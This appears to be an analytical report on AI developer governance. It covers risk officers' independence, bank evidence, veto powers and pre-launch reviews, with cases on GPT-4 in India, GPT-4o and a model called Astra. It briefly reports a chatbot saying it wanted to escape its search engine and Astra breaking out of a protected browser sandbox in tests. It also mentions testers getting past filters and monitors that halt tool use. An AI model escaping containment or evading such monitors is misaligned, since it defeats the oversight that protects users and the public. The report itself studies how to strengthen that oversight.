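These numbers are illustrative, and the true correlation at any AI developer is unknown, but they show how a company could trade expertise against independence. A risk team that misses 30% of problems, for reasons unrelated to why the researchers miss them, is a more useful second check than an expert team that misses 10% but shares many of the researchers' blind spots. The two teams would be equally useful if the less expert one missed 55%. If it missed 80%, it would add very little despite its independence.

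The formula covers only whether somebody notices the problem. Noticing it doesn't help if the risk team is afraid to report it or if nobody listens to the team.

### Evidence from banks on reporting lines

The best-known study of whom a CRO should report to is Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They collected data on 372 US banks as of 2006 and compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had information on reporting lines for only 85 banks, most of them large.

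The study found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than banks with neither of the two reporting lines studied, after adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics. Where the CRO reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 to 37 points lower. These differences are very large, given that the average bank among the 85 lost about 26% of its share value. Having a CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to returns.

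Aebi and colleagues think the explanation is that the two jobs conflict, because a chief executive wants growth and a CRO who works for the chief executive can't do much to limit the risks that growth brings. They recommend that the CRO and the chief executive both report to the board, and accept that this may reduce a bank's returns in normal years.

However, only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported directly to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If the shares of one bank in a group of six became worthless instead of falling by 26%, the group's average return would be about 12 percentage points lower. The banks also chose their own reporting lines. A cautious board may both avoid risky mortgages and ask to hear from the CRO directly, in which case the reporting line would be a sign of caution rather than its cause. The researchers acknowledge that they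 had no valid statistical method for ruling this out.

Share returns are also an imperfect guide for AI developers because they measure losses to shareholders, while much of the worst harm from an AI model would fall on other people.

### Evidence on standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the CRO's standing within the bank. Their sample was 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts into a risk management index:

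- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

None of these records whom the CRO reported to. The index therefore measures seniority and the board's expertise at least as much as independence.

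The main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index one year had lower tail risk the next. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a fall in tail risk of 5.4% to 13.2%, depending on the method. That would take the sample average from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

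Ellul and Yerramilli did more than Aebi and colleagues to separate cause from coincidence. One of their tests compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture between banks. But after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its CRO in the same year, and they consider it very difficult to distinguish this from an effect of the CRO. They also found that the banks hit hardest in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk functions more than others afterwards. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly, and that the strength of its risk function partly reflects that attitude.

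### Studies that found no benefit

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a later study that used the Dodd-Frank Act as a natural experiment. The Act forced some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a CRO, and the researchers compared these banks with others that already had them. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise, and 83% no significant change. The researchers concluded that the requirement had no effect on risk.

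This result casts more doubt on the value of having a CRO than on the value of the CRO's independence. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study that covered 94 banks, explains that the law required the CRO to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The researchers could not tell from the banks' filings whether this happened. A bank that created the post only to satisfy the law might well have given the CRO little more than a reporting line on paper. The researchers see their findings as complementing those of Ellul and Yerramilli, because other features of risk management may matter more than having a CRO.

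*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* similarly found that banks legally required to create a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to have one were less risky, especially if its members knew more about risk. Interviews for the paper showed that the committees did real monitoring, but that tasks required by regulators left less room for it.

CROs may even have increased some risks. According to the University of Toronto, Kim Pernell and her colleagues examined the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks with a CRO made more use of the riskiest derivatives, but not of safer, more traditional ones. Pernell suggests that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to maximise profits for a given level of risk. Of the six parts, these CROs failed on goals, even if they had no trading desk to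 run. As with the other studies, the cause could run the other way, since a bank that planned to buy more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO.

Pernell also suggests that other managers became less careful because they thought someone else was handling risk. The same effect would weaken a second review at an AI developer. For example, a research team might miss 10% of problems when it works alone, but 20% once it knows that a risk team will check its work. If the risk team misses 10% and the correlation between the two teams' misses is 0.5, then 8% of problems get past both teams, only two percentage points fewer than the research team would miss alone.

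The bank studies give an AI developer little reason to expect much from simply creating the title of chief risk officer. They give somewhat more support for giving the officer high standing and having expert directors on the board. The direct evidence for having the officer report to the board comes from only 13 banks, so the case for it depends mostly on the common-sense argument that people are reluctant to criticise whoever controls their career.

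### A chief scientist as risk officer

Both known holders of Anthropic's RSO post were co-founders with senior technical jobs. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than a hired manager and can call any director, so the arrangement does well on some of the six parts. It does badly on goals, because a chief scientist who approves a model is partly judging their own research programme and is likely to share the assumptions of the people who trained it.

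The usual defence of having the chief scientist also serve as risk officer is that people outside research cannot judge the evidence. Deciding whether a model has doubled the pace of AI research, for example, requires someone who knows how that research works. This is a good reason for the risk officer to consult the chief scientist, but a weaker reason for one person to hold both roles, because a former research lead who no longer runs projects could understand the same evidence.

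The knowledge of a chief risk officer who came from research would go out of date quickly, perhaps within a year or two, so the company might make the job a fixed term and appoint a new researcher each time. The officer would then need some protection when the term ended, because someone who expected to return to a team under the chief scientist would have a reason to avoid annoying the chief scientist.

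### A safety head under the head of research

OpenAI's head of safety has reported to a research executive since the company merged its safety and research groups in July 2026. A research executive may take safety seriously but is also responsible for delivering models, and normally has a large say in the safety head's pay, staff and promotion.

Charles Cresson Wood, a consultant who writes for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, argues that an AI risk officer should report through a different management chain from the executive in charge of AI. He compares the position to that of security and privacy chiefs who report to the head of information technology, where he says business goals often take priority. His opinion piece is mainly about companies that use AI, but the conflict is at least as strong at a company that builds it.

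A safety team inside the research organisation, like other embedded specialists, hears about problems early. If OpenAI moved such a team to its legal department, the team's members might soon be too far removed from the research to judge the evidence.

But the need for expertise affects where the safety team should work and what it should see, and has little bearing on who should control its head's career. The company could leave the team where it is and have a board committee set the safety head's pay, approve any transfer and receive the head's reports unedited. The head could still attend the same research meetings.

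### Shares before a stock market listing

Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), and on 18 November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described the listing as upcoming. A risk officer who owns shares will find it particularly difficult to object to a launch in the months before a listing.

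Suppose a risk officer earns $500,000 a year and owns shares worth $20 million at the expected listing price. Delaying a new model by three months would lower that price by 10% and cost the officer $2 million, or four years' salary. Releasing the model on time carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the share price. The officer's expected loss from the accident is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is one-twentieth of the loss from the delay.

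An accident might kill people who have never heard of the company. The share price would reflect that harm only to the extent that the company had to pay for it or lost customers. Owning shares therefore gives a risk officer some reason to protect the company, but much less reason to protect anyone else.

Research on banks gives little reason to think that paying executives in shares makes them more cautious. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, who found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 crisis when more of the chief executive's pay came from shares and options. If anything, those banks did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares before the crisis and lost a great deal of money, so they seem to have misjudged the risks rather than knowingly passed them on to others. The study covered chief executives, and risk officers might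 behave differently.

Skilled researchers expect shares, so if risk staff couldn't have any, the best candidates might stay in research and leave the evidence to people less able to judge it. An AI developer can avoid this by paying risk staff as much as researchers in another form, for example cash. It could hold back part of the cash for several years and cancel that part if the officer concealed a serious problem. This fits the findings of Ellul and Yerramilli, who left out the CRO's shares and options when they compared the CRO's pay with the chief executive's.

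It is harder to make a risk officer independent if they already own shares in the company. The officer could commit to selling the shares on a fixed schedule, but employees usually can't sell freely before the company goes public. Until then, someone without a financial stake should at least review the officer's decisions. At Anthropic, the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, although they would need technical help.

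### A risk team that relies on the researchers' tests

A risk team that has its own budget, reports directly to the board and holds no company shares can still depend on the research team for its evidence. Schuett reports a warning from research on the three lines model that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This can happen even if nobody hides anything. If the researchers test a model with poorly chosen prompts and wrongly conclude that it can't help with a cyberattack, a risk team that reads only their results will make the same mistake, so the correlation in the formula would be close to 1 for errors in the tests themselves.

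The risk manager in the earlier bond example avoided this problem by using prices from outside the trading desk. AI models have no market price, so the closest equivalent is for the risk team to run some tests itself.

The risk team doesn't have to repeat all of the researchers' tests. Suppose the researchers ran 100 tests, five of which were faulty, and that repeating a faulty test always reveals the fault. If the risk team repeats 10 tests chosen at random, it has a 42% chance of finding at least one faulty test. If it repeats 30, the chance rises to 84%. The risk team should choose which tests to repeat, and choose them late, so that the researchers cannot prepare those more carefully than the rest. It should also design a few tests of its own, because repeating a test will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.

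The objection about expertise is strongest here because getting the most out of a new model takes skill and practice, but people can learn to test a model without having trained it. METR's staff did not build Anthropic's models, yet they found weaknesses in the company's reasoning about automated research. Outsiders most often lack access, which a company can grant. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that can give outsiders this access can give its own risk staff at least as much.

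To do its checks, the risk team would also need computing power that research teams want for training. If the head of research allocates it, the risk team has to request it from the people it is checking. The board could instead set aside a fixed share for the risk team before each large training run begins.

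## Powers to advise, escalate and veto

A risk officer who is well paid and hard to dismiss may be independent enough to object to a launch but still have no way of stopping it. The effect of an objection depends on the officer's formal powers, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens when the officer opposes a launch that the chief executive supports.

### The scale of powers

| Power | What happens if the officer says no and the chief executive says yes |
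|---|---|
| Advice | The launch goes ahead, and the chief executive did not have to ask |
| Mandatory consultation | The launch goes ahead once the chief executive has heard the officer |
| Recorded objection | The launch goes ahead, and the officer's reasons go on file |
| Escalation to the board | The directors hear the objection and can stop the launch, which may go ahead in the meantime |
| Joint approval | The launch waits until both agree |
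| Veto with override | The launch stops unless a named senior body reverses the veto |
| Final veto | The launch stops, and nobody in the company can reverse the veto |

The largest increase in the officer's power is between escalation and joint approval, because it determines whether a launch can go ahead while people still disagree about it. Suppose the directors next meet 12 days after a planned launch. If the officer can only escalate, the public may have the model for 12 days before the directors discuss it. The directors could then withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but they could not recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people had already downloaded.

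A launch that needs joint approval cannot proceed until the officer signs, whereas a launch subject to a veto proceeds unless the officer blocks it. On paper, joint approval can stop a launch as firmly as a final veto. It ranks lower here because the officer shares the decision with the chief executive and may find it hard to keep refusing alone if the company has no rule for settling a deadlock.

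Powers weaker than a veto can still matter. A chief executive can launch over a recorded objection with no immediate consequence, but after an accident the objection would show that the company knew about the danger.

### The banking rules on vetoes

The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (2021), the version in force, set out how these powers should work in EU banks. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) keeps their wording on challenges and vetoes.

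Under the guidelines, the head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by the bank's management and by its management body (the EBA's term for the board). The bank should formally document the grounds for any objection and have a stricter approval process for decisions the head of risk opposes. The EBA leaves the details to the bank, which might require a larger majority or a vote of the full board instead of a committee.

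A bank does not have to give its head of risk a veto. If it grants one, it should specify which decisions the veto covers, how to appeal, and how the management body will be involved. For example, a bank might allow a veto on any loan above €50 million, give the head of lending five days to appeal to the executive directors, and report every overturned veto to the non-executives.

The EBA's veto is meant for decisions made below the management body, such as those on loans, investments or trading limits. The chief executive of an EU bank normally sits on that body, so the veto would not stop a decision that the chief executive and the other directors made together. The head of risk would instead have to rely on a documented objection and the stricter approval process.

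The timing rules also help. Before a bank decides on a material change or an exceptional transaction, its risk function should assess the effect on overall risk and report directly to the management body. At an AI developer, the risk team would similarly report to the directors before a major launch.

### Why final vetoes are rare

Risk officers make mistakes, and a final veto leaves no way to correct them. Suppose an officer reviews 100 models, ten of which are too dangerous to release, and vetoes eight of the dangerous ones and nine of the 90 safe ones. If the vetoes are final, all 17 models stay unreleased. If the directors can hear appeals, they might reverse six of the nine mistaken vetoes but also two of the eight sound ones. This would release six safe models and two dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is less than three times as bad as holding back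 a safe one.

The harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic would be far more than three times as bad. The argument from mistakes therefore supports allowing appeals much better for ordinary risks than for catastrophic ones, unless the directors are very good at recognising a sound objection.

A second difficulty, which applies to every kind of risk, is that directors are responsible for the company and can usually replace an employee or amend an internal policy. They may soon remove both a final veto and the officer who used it. A final veto also gives the chief executive a reason to choose an officer who seldom refuses. Officers may well use a veto more often if it is open to appeal, because someone else could then correct a mistake.

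### A disagreement at Anthropic

The following dispute shows how these powers work at AI developers. A company plans to release a model on Thursday. Testers took 30 hours to get past its filters against biological weapons requests, and the person responsible for risk wants three more weeks to strengthen them. The chief executive thinks the filters are good enough and expects a competitor to launch the following week.

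At Anthropic, the person responsible for risk would be the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the RSO together make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The RSO also approves relevant deployment decisions, which matters because Anthropic does not publish a new Risk Report with every model. This seems to mean that the chief executive and the RSO must both agree, so the RSO could block a launch by refusing.

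The policy has no rule for resolving the dispute. It gives neither officer a casting vote and does not require them to go to the board. They must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after they approve a report, but not after a refusal. The RSO could still approach the board, which could presumably settle the dispute. The chief executive might instead try to replace the RSO, since the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO.

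If the chief executive launched the model anyway, staff could report a breach of the policy, but the model would probably be in use before the board heard about it.

The dispute would follow a different process if the chief executive argued that competitors' models already gave attackers similar help. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so agreement between the chief executive and the RSO is not enough.

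A stricter rule makes sense here, because almost any developer can point to a competitor that is about as dangerous. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major" role. If the chief executive and the RSO make that judgment, they also decide whether anyone else gets a vote.

The trust's power to refuse approval in these cases is close to a final veto, since the policy provides no appeal. However, the board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, even without its consent. The directors could therefore remove the veto, although the trust chooses some of them and Anthropic would have to publish the change by the day it took effect.

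### The same disagreement at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are in an appendix to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December. The company's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the same appendix for details of how it governs deployment.

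If the dispute arose at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would review the filters. OpenAI's leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. If the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend changes. It is supposed to keep any further steps as targeted and undisruptive as possible, so it might recommend launching on Thursday with detailed biology answers available only to vetted researchers, rather than delaying the launch by three weeks.

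If the chief executive rejects this too, the launch goes ahead. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice. This makes the group's power slightly weaker than mandatory consultation, although OpenAI normally expects it to review every launch the framework covers. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, so an objection would leave a record. Employees can ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information.

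The dispute could reach the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can also reverse a launch. But OpenAI does not commit to telling the committee whenever leadership rejects the group's advice, or to telling it before the launch. Banks covered by the OCC's standards must report such disagreements to their board or its risk committee.

The OpenAI framework of May 2026 rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but leadership decides whether to accept that risk. A chief executive who disagrees with the group can therefore conclude that the level is acceptable, though the company must document why. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework does not specify whether they could hold back a European launch that leadership had approved.

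OpenAI also treats the argument about competitors differently from Anthropic. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit what OpenAI's leadership may decide. Anthropic's rule seems harder to bypass because it requires people besides the chief executive to agree.

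The Safety Advisory Group has more influence at some earlier points. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so a product team could not avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update. The framework's default is also that OpenAI should halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Leadership could presumably reject a finding that a model is at that level, but if it accepted the finding and continued development anyway, it would be breaking a published rule.

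### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Other developers' frameworks are less specific about disagreements. They describe the conditions for a launch much better than what happens when someone thinks those conditions have not been met. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks and gave ten of them at least 50% for their rules on when to go ahead with a model, but gave seven 10% or less for having a function that challenges management.

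At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance would receive a recommendation about filters and could presumably reject it. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" when describing its governance. That phrase does not show whether the company's councils could stop a launch or only comment on it.

Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A chief executive could therefore argue that the rule did not apply because a competitor's model offered the same help, and this could remove the reason to stop. At Anthropic, by contrast, a similar argument would involve the board and the trust.

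Two less prominent frameworks are clearer about who is told bad news. Amazon's evaluators must report a model that exceeds a critical threshold to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, so the head of development cannot be the only senior person who knows. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or risk management committee, so a dispute would reach the directors without anyone having to escalate it.

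### Whether a veto weakens the first line's responsibility

The main objection to a veto is that it may make the people who build a model less careful. If the risk officer can stop a launch, the head of research may treat the officer's silence as proof that the model is safe, and put more effort into getting the model approved than into checking it. After an accident, each could blame the other. The EBA guards against this by holding the business units, and ultimately the management body, accountable for decisions even when the risk function takes part in them.

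The roles can blur. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) belonged to the first or second line of defence. They reviewed the 2025 policy, but the RSO still approves deployments.

Supporters of a veto can reply that stopping a launch is different from approving one. The company could require the head of research to sign a statement that the safeguards are adequate, with reasons, before the risk officer sees the evidence. The officer could then block the launch but not approve it, as at banks where the CRO can veto loans but not vote for them. If the safeguards later failed, the head of research would be on record as having called them adequate. Removing the veto would not guarantee clear responsibility either, because a chief executive who only has to consult a risk team can still cite that consultation afterwards.

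The reply seems right about vetoes, but it fails as a defence of joint approval, in which the officer and the chief executive sign the same decision. This judgement is based on reasoning about incentives rather than data, because the bank studies described earlier did not measure veto powers.

A veto that only the directors can override looks like the best compromise for severe risks. In the dispute over the filters, the launch would wait while a board committee held an urgent call on Wednesday evening, and the directors would have to record their reasons if they let the launch go ahead. This would work only if the directors understood the evidence and the officer used the veto sparingly. If every third launch ended in an appeal, the directors would in effect be running launches. The company could prevent this by limiting the veto to defined grounds, such as a missing test or a safeguard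 that falls short of the company's own standard.

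## Risk review before a model launch

A risk officer can veto a launch only if they hear about it in time and have enough evidence to judge it. Banks arrange this through new-product approval, an internal review required before they offer customers something new. AI developers review new models in a similar way, but since 2022 one model has launched without the review, another had about a week for the final tests, and one company has planned to automate most of its reviews.

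### New-product approval in banks

The EBA's 2021 guidelines require each bank to have a written policy for approving new products. The policy covers new markets, products and services, significant changes to existing ones, and exceptional transactions. Each bank writes its own definitions of "new" and "significant", so it could choose definitions that exclude awkward cases from review. To prevent this, the EBA lets the risk function require a full review of a change that the business considers minor.

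In the United States, the OCC's *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017) covers similar topics for national banks. The guidance it replaced, OCC (2004), treated a product as modified if a change significantly altered its underlying risk. Starting to offer a mortgage to people who can't prove their income would have counted, for example, but renaming the mortgage would not.

According to the supervisory guidance on Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, risk and compliance staff must take part in the approval, and EU supervisors check that they do. The OCC also expects the business to consult other departments that the product affects, such as legal, accounting and information technology. Someone in technology may know, for example, that the bank's systems can't calculate interest on a new loan correctly.

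Under the EBA's guidelines, the bank has to consider the law, its pricing models, the effect on its capital, and whether it has the staff and tools to manage the product, as well as expected profits. The risk function assesses what could happen in several scenarios and looks for weaknesses in the bank's controls. The bank should not start until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks.

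A bank can approve a product within limits, although neither regulator prescribes a separate procedure for conditional approval. It might offer a new business loan to 200 customers for six months, lend no more than €20 million in total, and decide on a wider launch after seeing how many borrowers pay on time. The OCC also expects the bank to plan how it would withdraw a product that performs badly.

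Review continues after approval. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC Provides Guidance for Banks on Managing Risk around New Activities* (2017) lists ongoing monitoring among the OCC's main principles, along with prior approval, risk policies and control of operational changes. The EBA's guidelines on retail products, amended in June 2026 to address environmental and social features, cover a product's design, its launch and later reviews over its life cycle (EBA, 2026).

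### The steps of a launch review

An AI developer could follow the same procedure for a model, with different evidence.

| Step | Bank product | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New product or significant change | New model, or a change in tools, users or safeguards that could raise a severe risk |
| Evidence file | Legal analysis, business plan, risk estimates | Capability tests, safeguard tests, known gaps, residual risk |
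| Second-line challenge | Risk and compliance staff question the assumptions | Risk team repeats some tests and looks for missing ones |
| Decision | Approve, reject or approve within limits | Release, delay, or release with fewer tools or users |
| Record | Reasons, limits and the people responsible | The same, plus the exact version of the model |
| Monitoring | Compare losses and complaints with the forecast | Compare misuse and safeguard failures with the forecast |
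| Reopening | Losses or risks exceed the limits | Evidence that the model is more capable, or its safeguards weaker, than the file assumed |

OpenAI's written Preparedness Framework already includes many of these steps. Staff compile a Capabilities Report, based mainly on automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways a launch could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the remaining risk.

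OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people may find better ways of using the model after its release. For example, a model may become more useful to an attacker when somebody publishes a new prompting technique. This makes monitoring more important than it is for most bank products, such as a loan, whose terms stay the same after the customer signs it. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards again if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

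The framework does not set a minimum time between completing these reports and launching the model, so a product team could follow every step and still leave reviewers only an afternoon to review them.

### An inconclusive result three days before launch

On Tuesday morning, the evidence file for a model due out on Friday is almost complete. The model scored far below the company's threshold on every biological test, but the cyber result is unclear. Testers gave the model 20 hard hacking tasks, and ten successes would trigger stronger safeguards. It solved seven and failed seven. The test computers crashed during the other six, so its score could be anything from seven to 13.

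The head of research wants to count the crashes as failures, because they happened on the longest tasks, which the model would probably have failed anyway. The risk team is less sure, because the model may have crashed the computers by doing something unusual. The team repeats the six tasks itself, which takes until Wednesday night. The model solves two, for a total of nine, one below the trigger.

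The result from only 20 tasks is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the tasks are a random sample of hard hacking problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 26% to 66%, which includes the 50% trigger. A test of 100 tasks with the same success rate would narrow the interval to about 36% to 55%, which still includes the trigger. More testing would help, but the company may have to decide without a clear answer.

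The engineers offer to train the model by Friday to refuse more hacking requests. That would produce a slightly different model, so the testers would have to repeat at least some of the biological tests, and there isn't time. A separate filter can block the same requests without changing the model.

On Thursday the company approves a limited release. Everyone can use the model for conversation and writing, with the filter on, but only 50 vetted security firms get the tool that lets it run code. Wider access to the tool depends on a 100-task test and a study by outside experts, both due within four weeks. If either is late, the restriction stays, so that the product team does not benefit from a delay.

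The record includes the crashed runs, the risk team's doubts and the person responsible for each condition. It also includes a forecast of no more than five serious cyber alerts per million conversations. In the first week there are 18 per million, and the review reopens. The cause may be curious users or an oversensitive filter, but because the company wrote down its forecast before the launch, it can't easily claim that it expected 18.

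These conditions suit a model that runs on the company's own servers, but a company that planned to publish the weights would have to resolve its doubts before releasing them.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2021, before there were any legal rules for model launches, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do, and the companies applied it to several models, including GPT-4.

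In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India without the board's approval. The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

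Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" there in late 2020, and that what it learned had informed the new Bing. Spokesperson Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but Microsoft eventually confirmed that they had.

The test might have been useful as a conditional approval. A trial in one country can reveal problems before a wider launch, and this one seems to have done so. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered the chatbot's odd behaviour months before a New York Times columnist published his conversation with it, in which it declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape the search engine. But without a review, nobody outside the product team had set limits for the trial or decided which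 complaints should stop it.

Microsoft may have considered the trial an experiment rather than a release, but the agreed trigger seems to cover it either way, since members of the public were using the model. The weakness was that the review started only if the product team asked for one. Companies can rely less on the team's cooperation by building the approval into their software, so that the servers don't offer a model to outside users until the reviewers have entered their decision.

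### GPT-4o and the week of testing

A review can also take place too late to affect the decision. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about five months after it introduced its Preparedness Framework, which required it to test the model for catastrophic risk before release. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that the safety team had to complete the tests in about a week. Employees told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

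OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the company's own description in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months before its release.

Both accounts may be right. The outside testers worked with snapshots from different stages of training, some with unfinished safeguards. They could find many faults early, but someone still had to test the version OpenAI was about to release, and that is probably the work that had to fit into a week.

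OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release, and the short schedule does not show that the rating was wrong. But if a worrying result had appeared on the sixth day, the testers would have had one day to check it, and everyone involved would have known the consequences of a delay. A company can ease this pressure by setting the release date based on when the evidence file is complete. If its policy requires ten working days between a complete file and a release, a test that finishes four days late delays the launch by four days, and nobody has to ask for an exception.

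### Meta's automated reviews

Meta changes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp so often that human reviewers can become a bottleneck. Its reviewers checked whether a new feature or algorithm might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

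Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep using human experts for "novel and complex issues". But NPR reported that the documents also showed the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Although most of these reviews concerned ordinary product changes rather than frontier model releases, AI developers will also have to decide which reviews to automate as their own updates become more frequent.

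Automatic approval makes sense when most changes are trivial, since reviewers who have to approve every new button colour have less time for the changes that matter. The risk is that dangerous changes will be wrongly sorted as trivial. If 50 of a company's 1,000 monthly changes are dangerous, and its questionnaire wrongly sends 10% of those for automatic approval, five dangerous changes launch each month without anyone having reviewed them.

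Human reviewers could check a random 5% of the automatic approvals. They would have about a 23% chance of selecting at least one of the five dangerous changes approved in a month, and about a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 60 approved in a year. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that a questionnaire is faulty, but they are unlikely to stop any particular launch. A company should not rely on them to catch a change that could contribute to thousands of deaths.

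The people who answer the questionnaire also want to launch the product, and the software assesses the risk from their description alone. A human reviewer could also read the code and try the feature.

### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is the clearest case of a review that changed both the date and the terms of a launch. The company had only preliminary results on 7 August, when Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, it restricted its own work on the model and expanded its testing.

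The evidence became much stronger over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. But Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

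When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk. OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions during tool use, and could stop a task automatically.

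OpenAI acknowledged that these conditions had drawbacks. The monitors could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Fried (2026) points out in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the limits would also hinder businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that the same abilities could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards.

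The weakest part of the review was the standard Astra had to meet. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives examples of adequate safeguards for the High level but not for the Critical level above it. OpenAI wrote that year that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and released Astra before publishing a new version.

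OpenAI described the safeguards it had chosen and some of their results, so outsiders could judge the safeguards but could not compare them with a detailed standard written before the company knew what Astra could do. A bank that wrote its lending criteria while deciding on its first loan would have a similar problem, because it might unknowingly choose criteria that the loan already met.

OpenAI continued to revise its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after the launch. The change log shows that six days later the company added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected some results on health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The health scores probably had no effect on the launch decision, but a similar error in a cyber test could have affected it.

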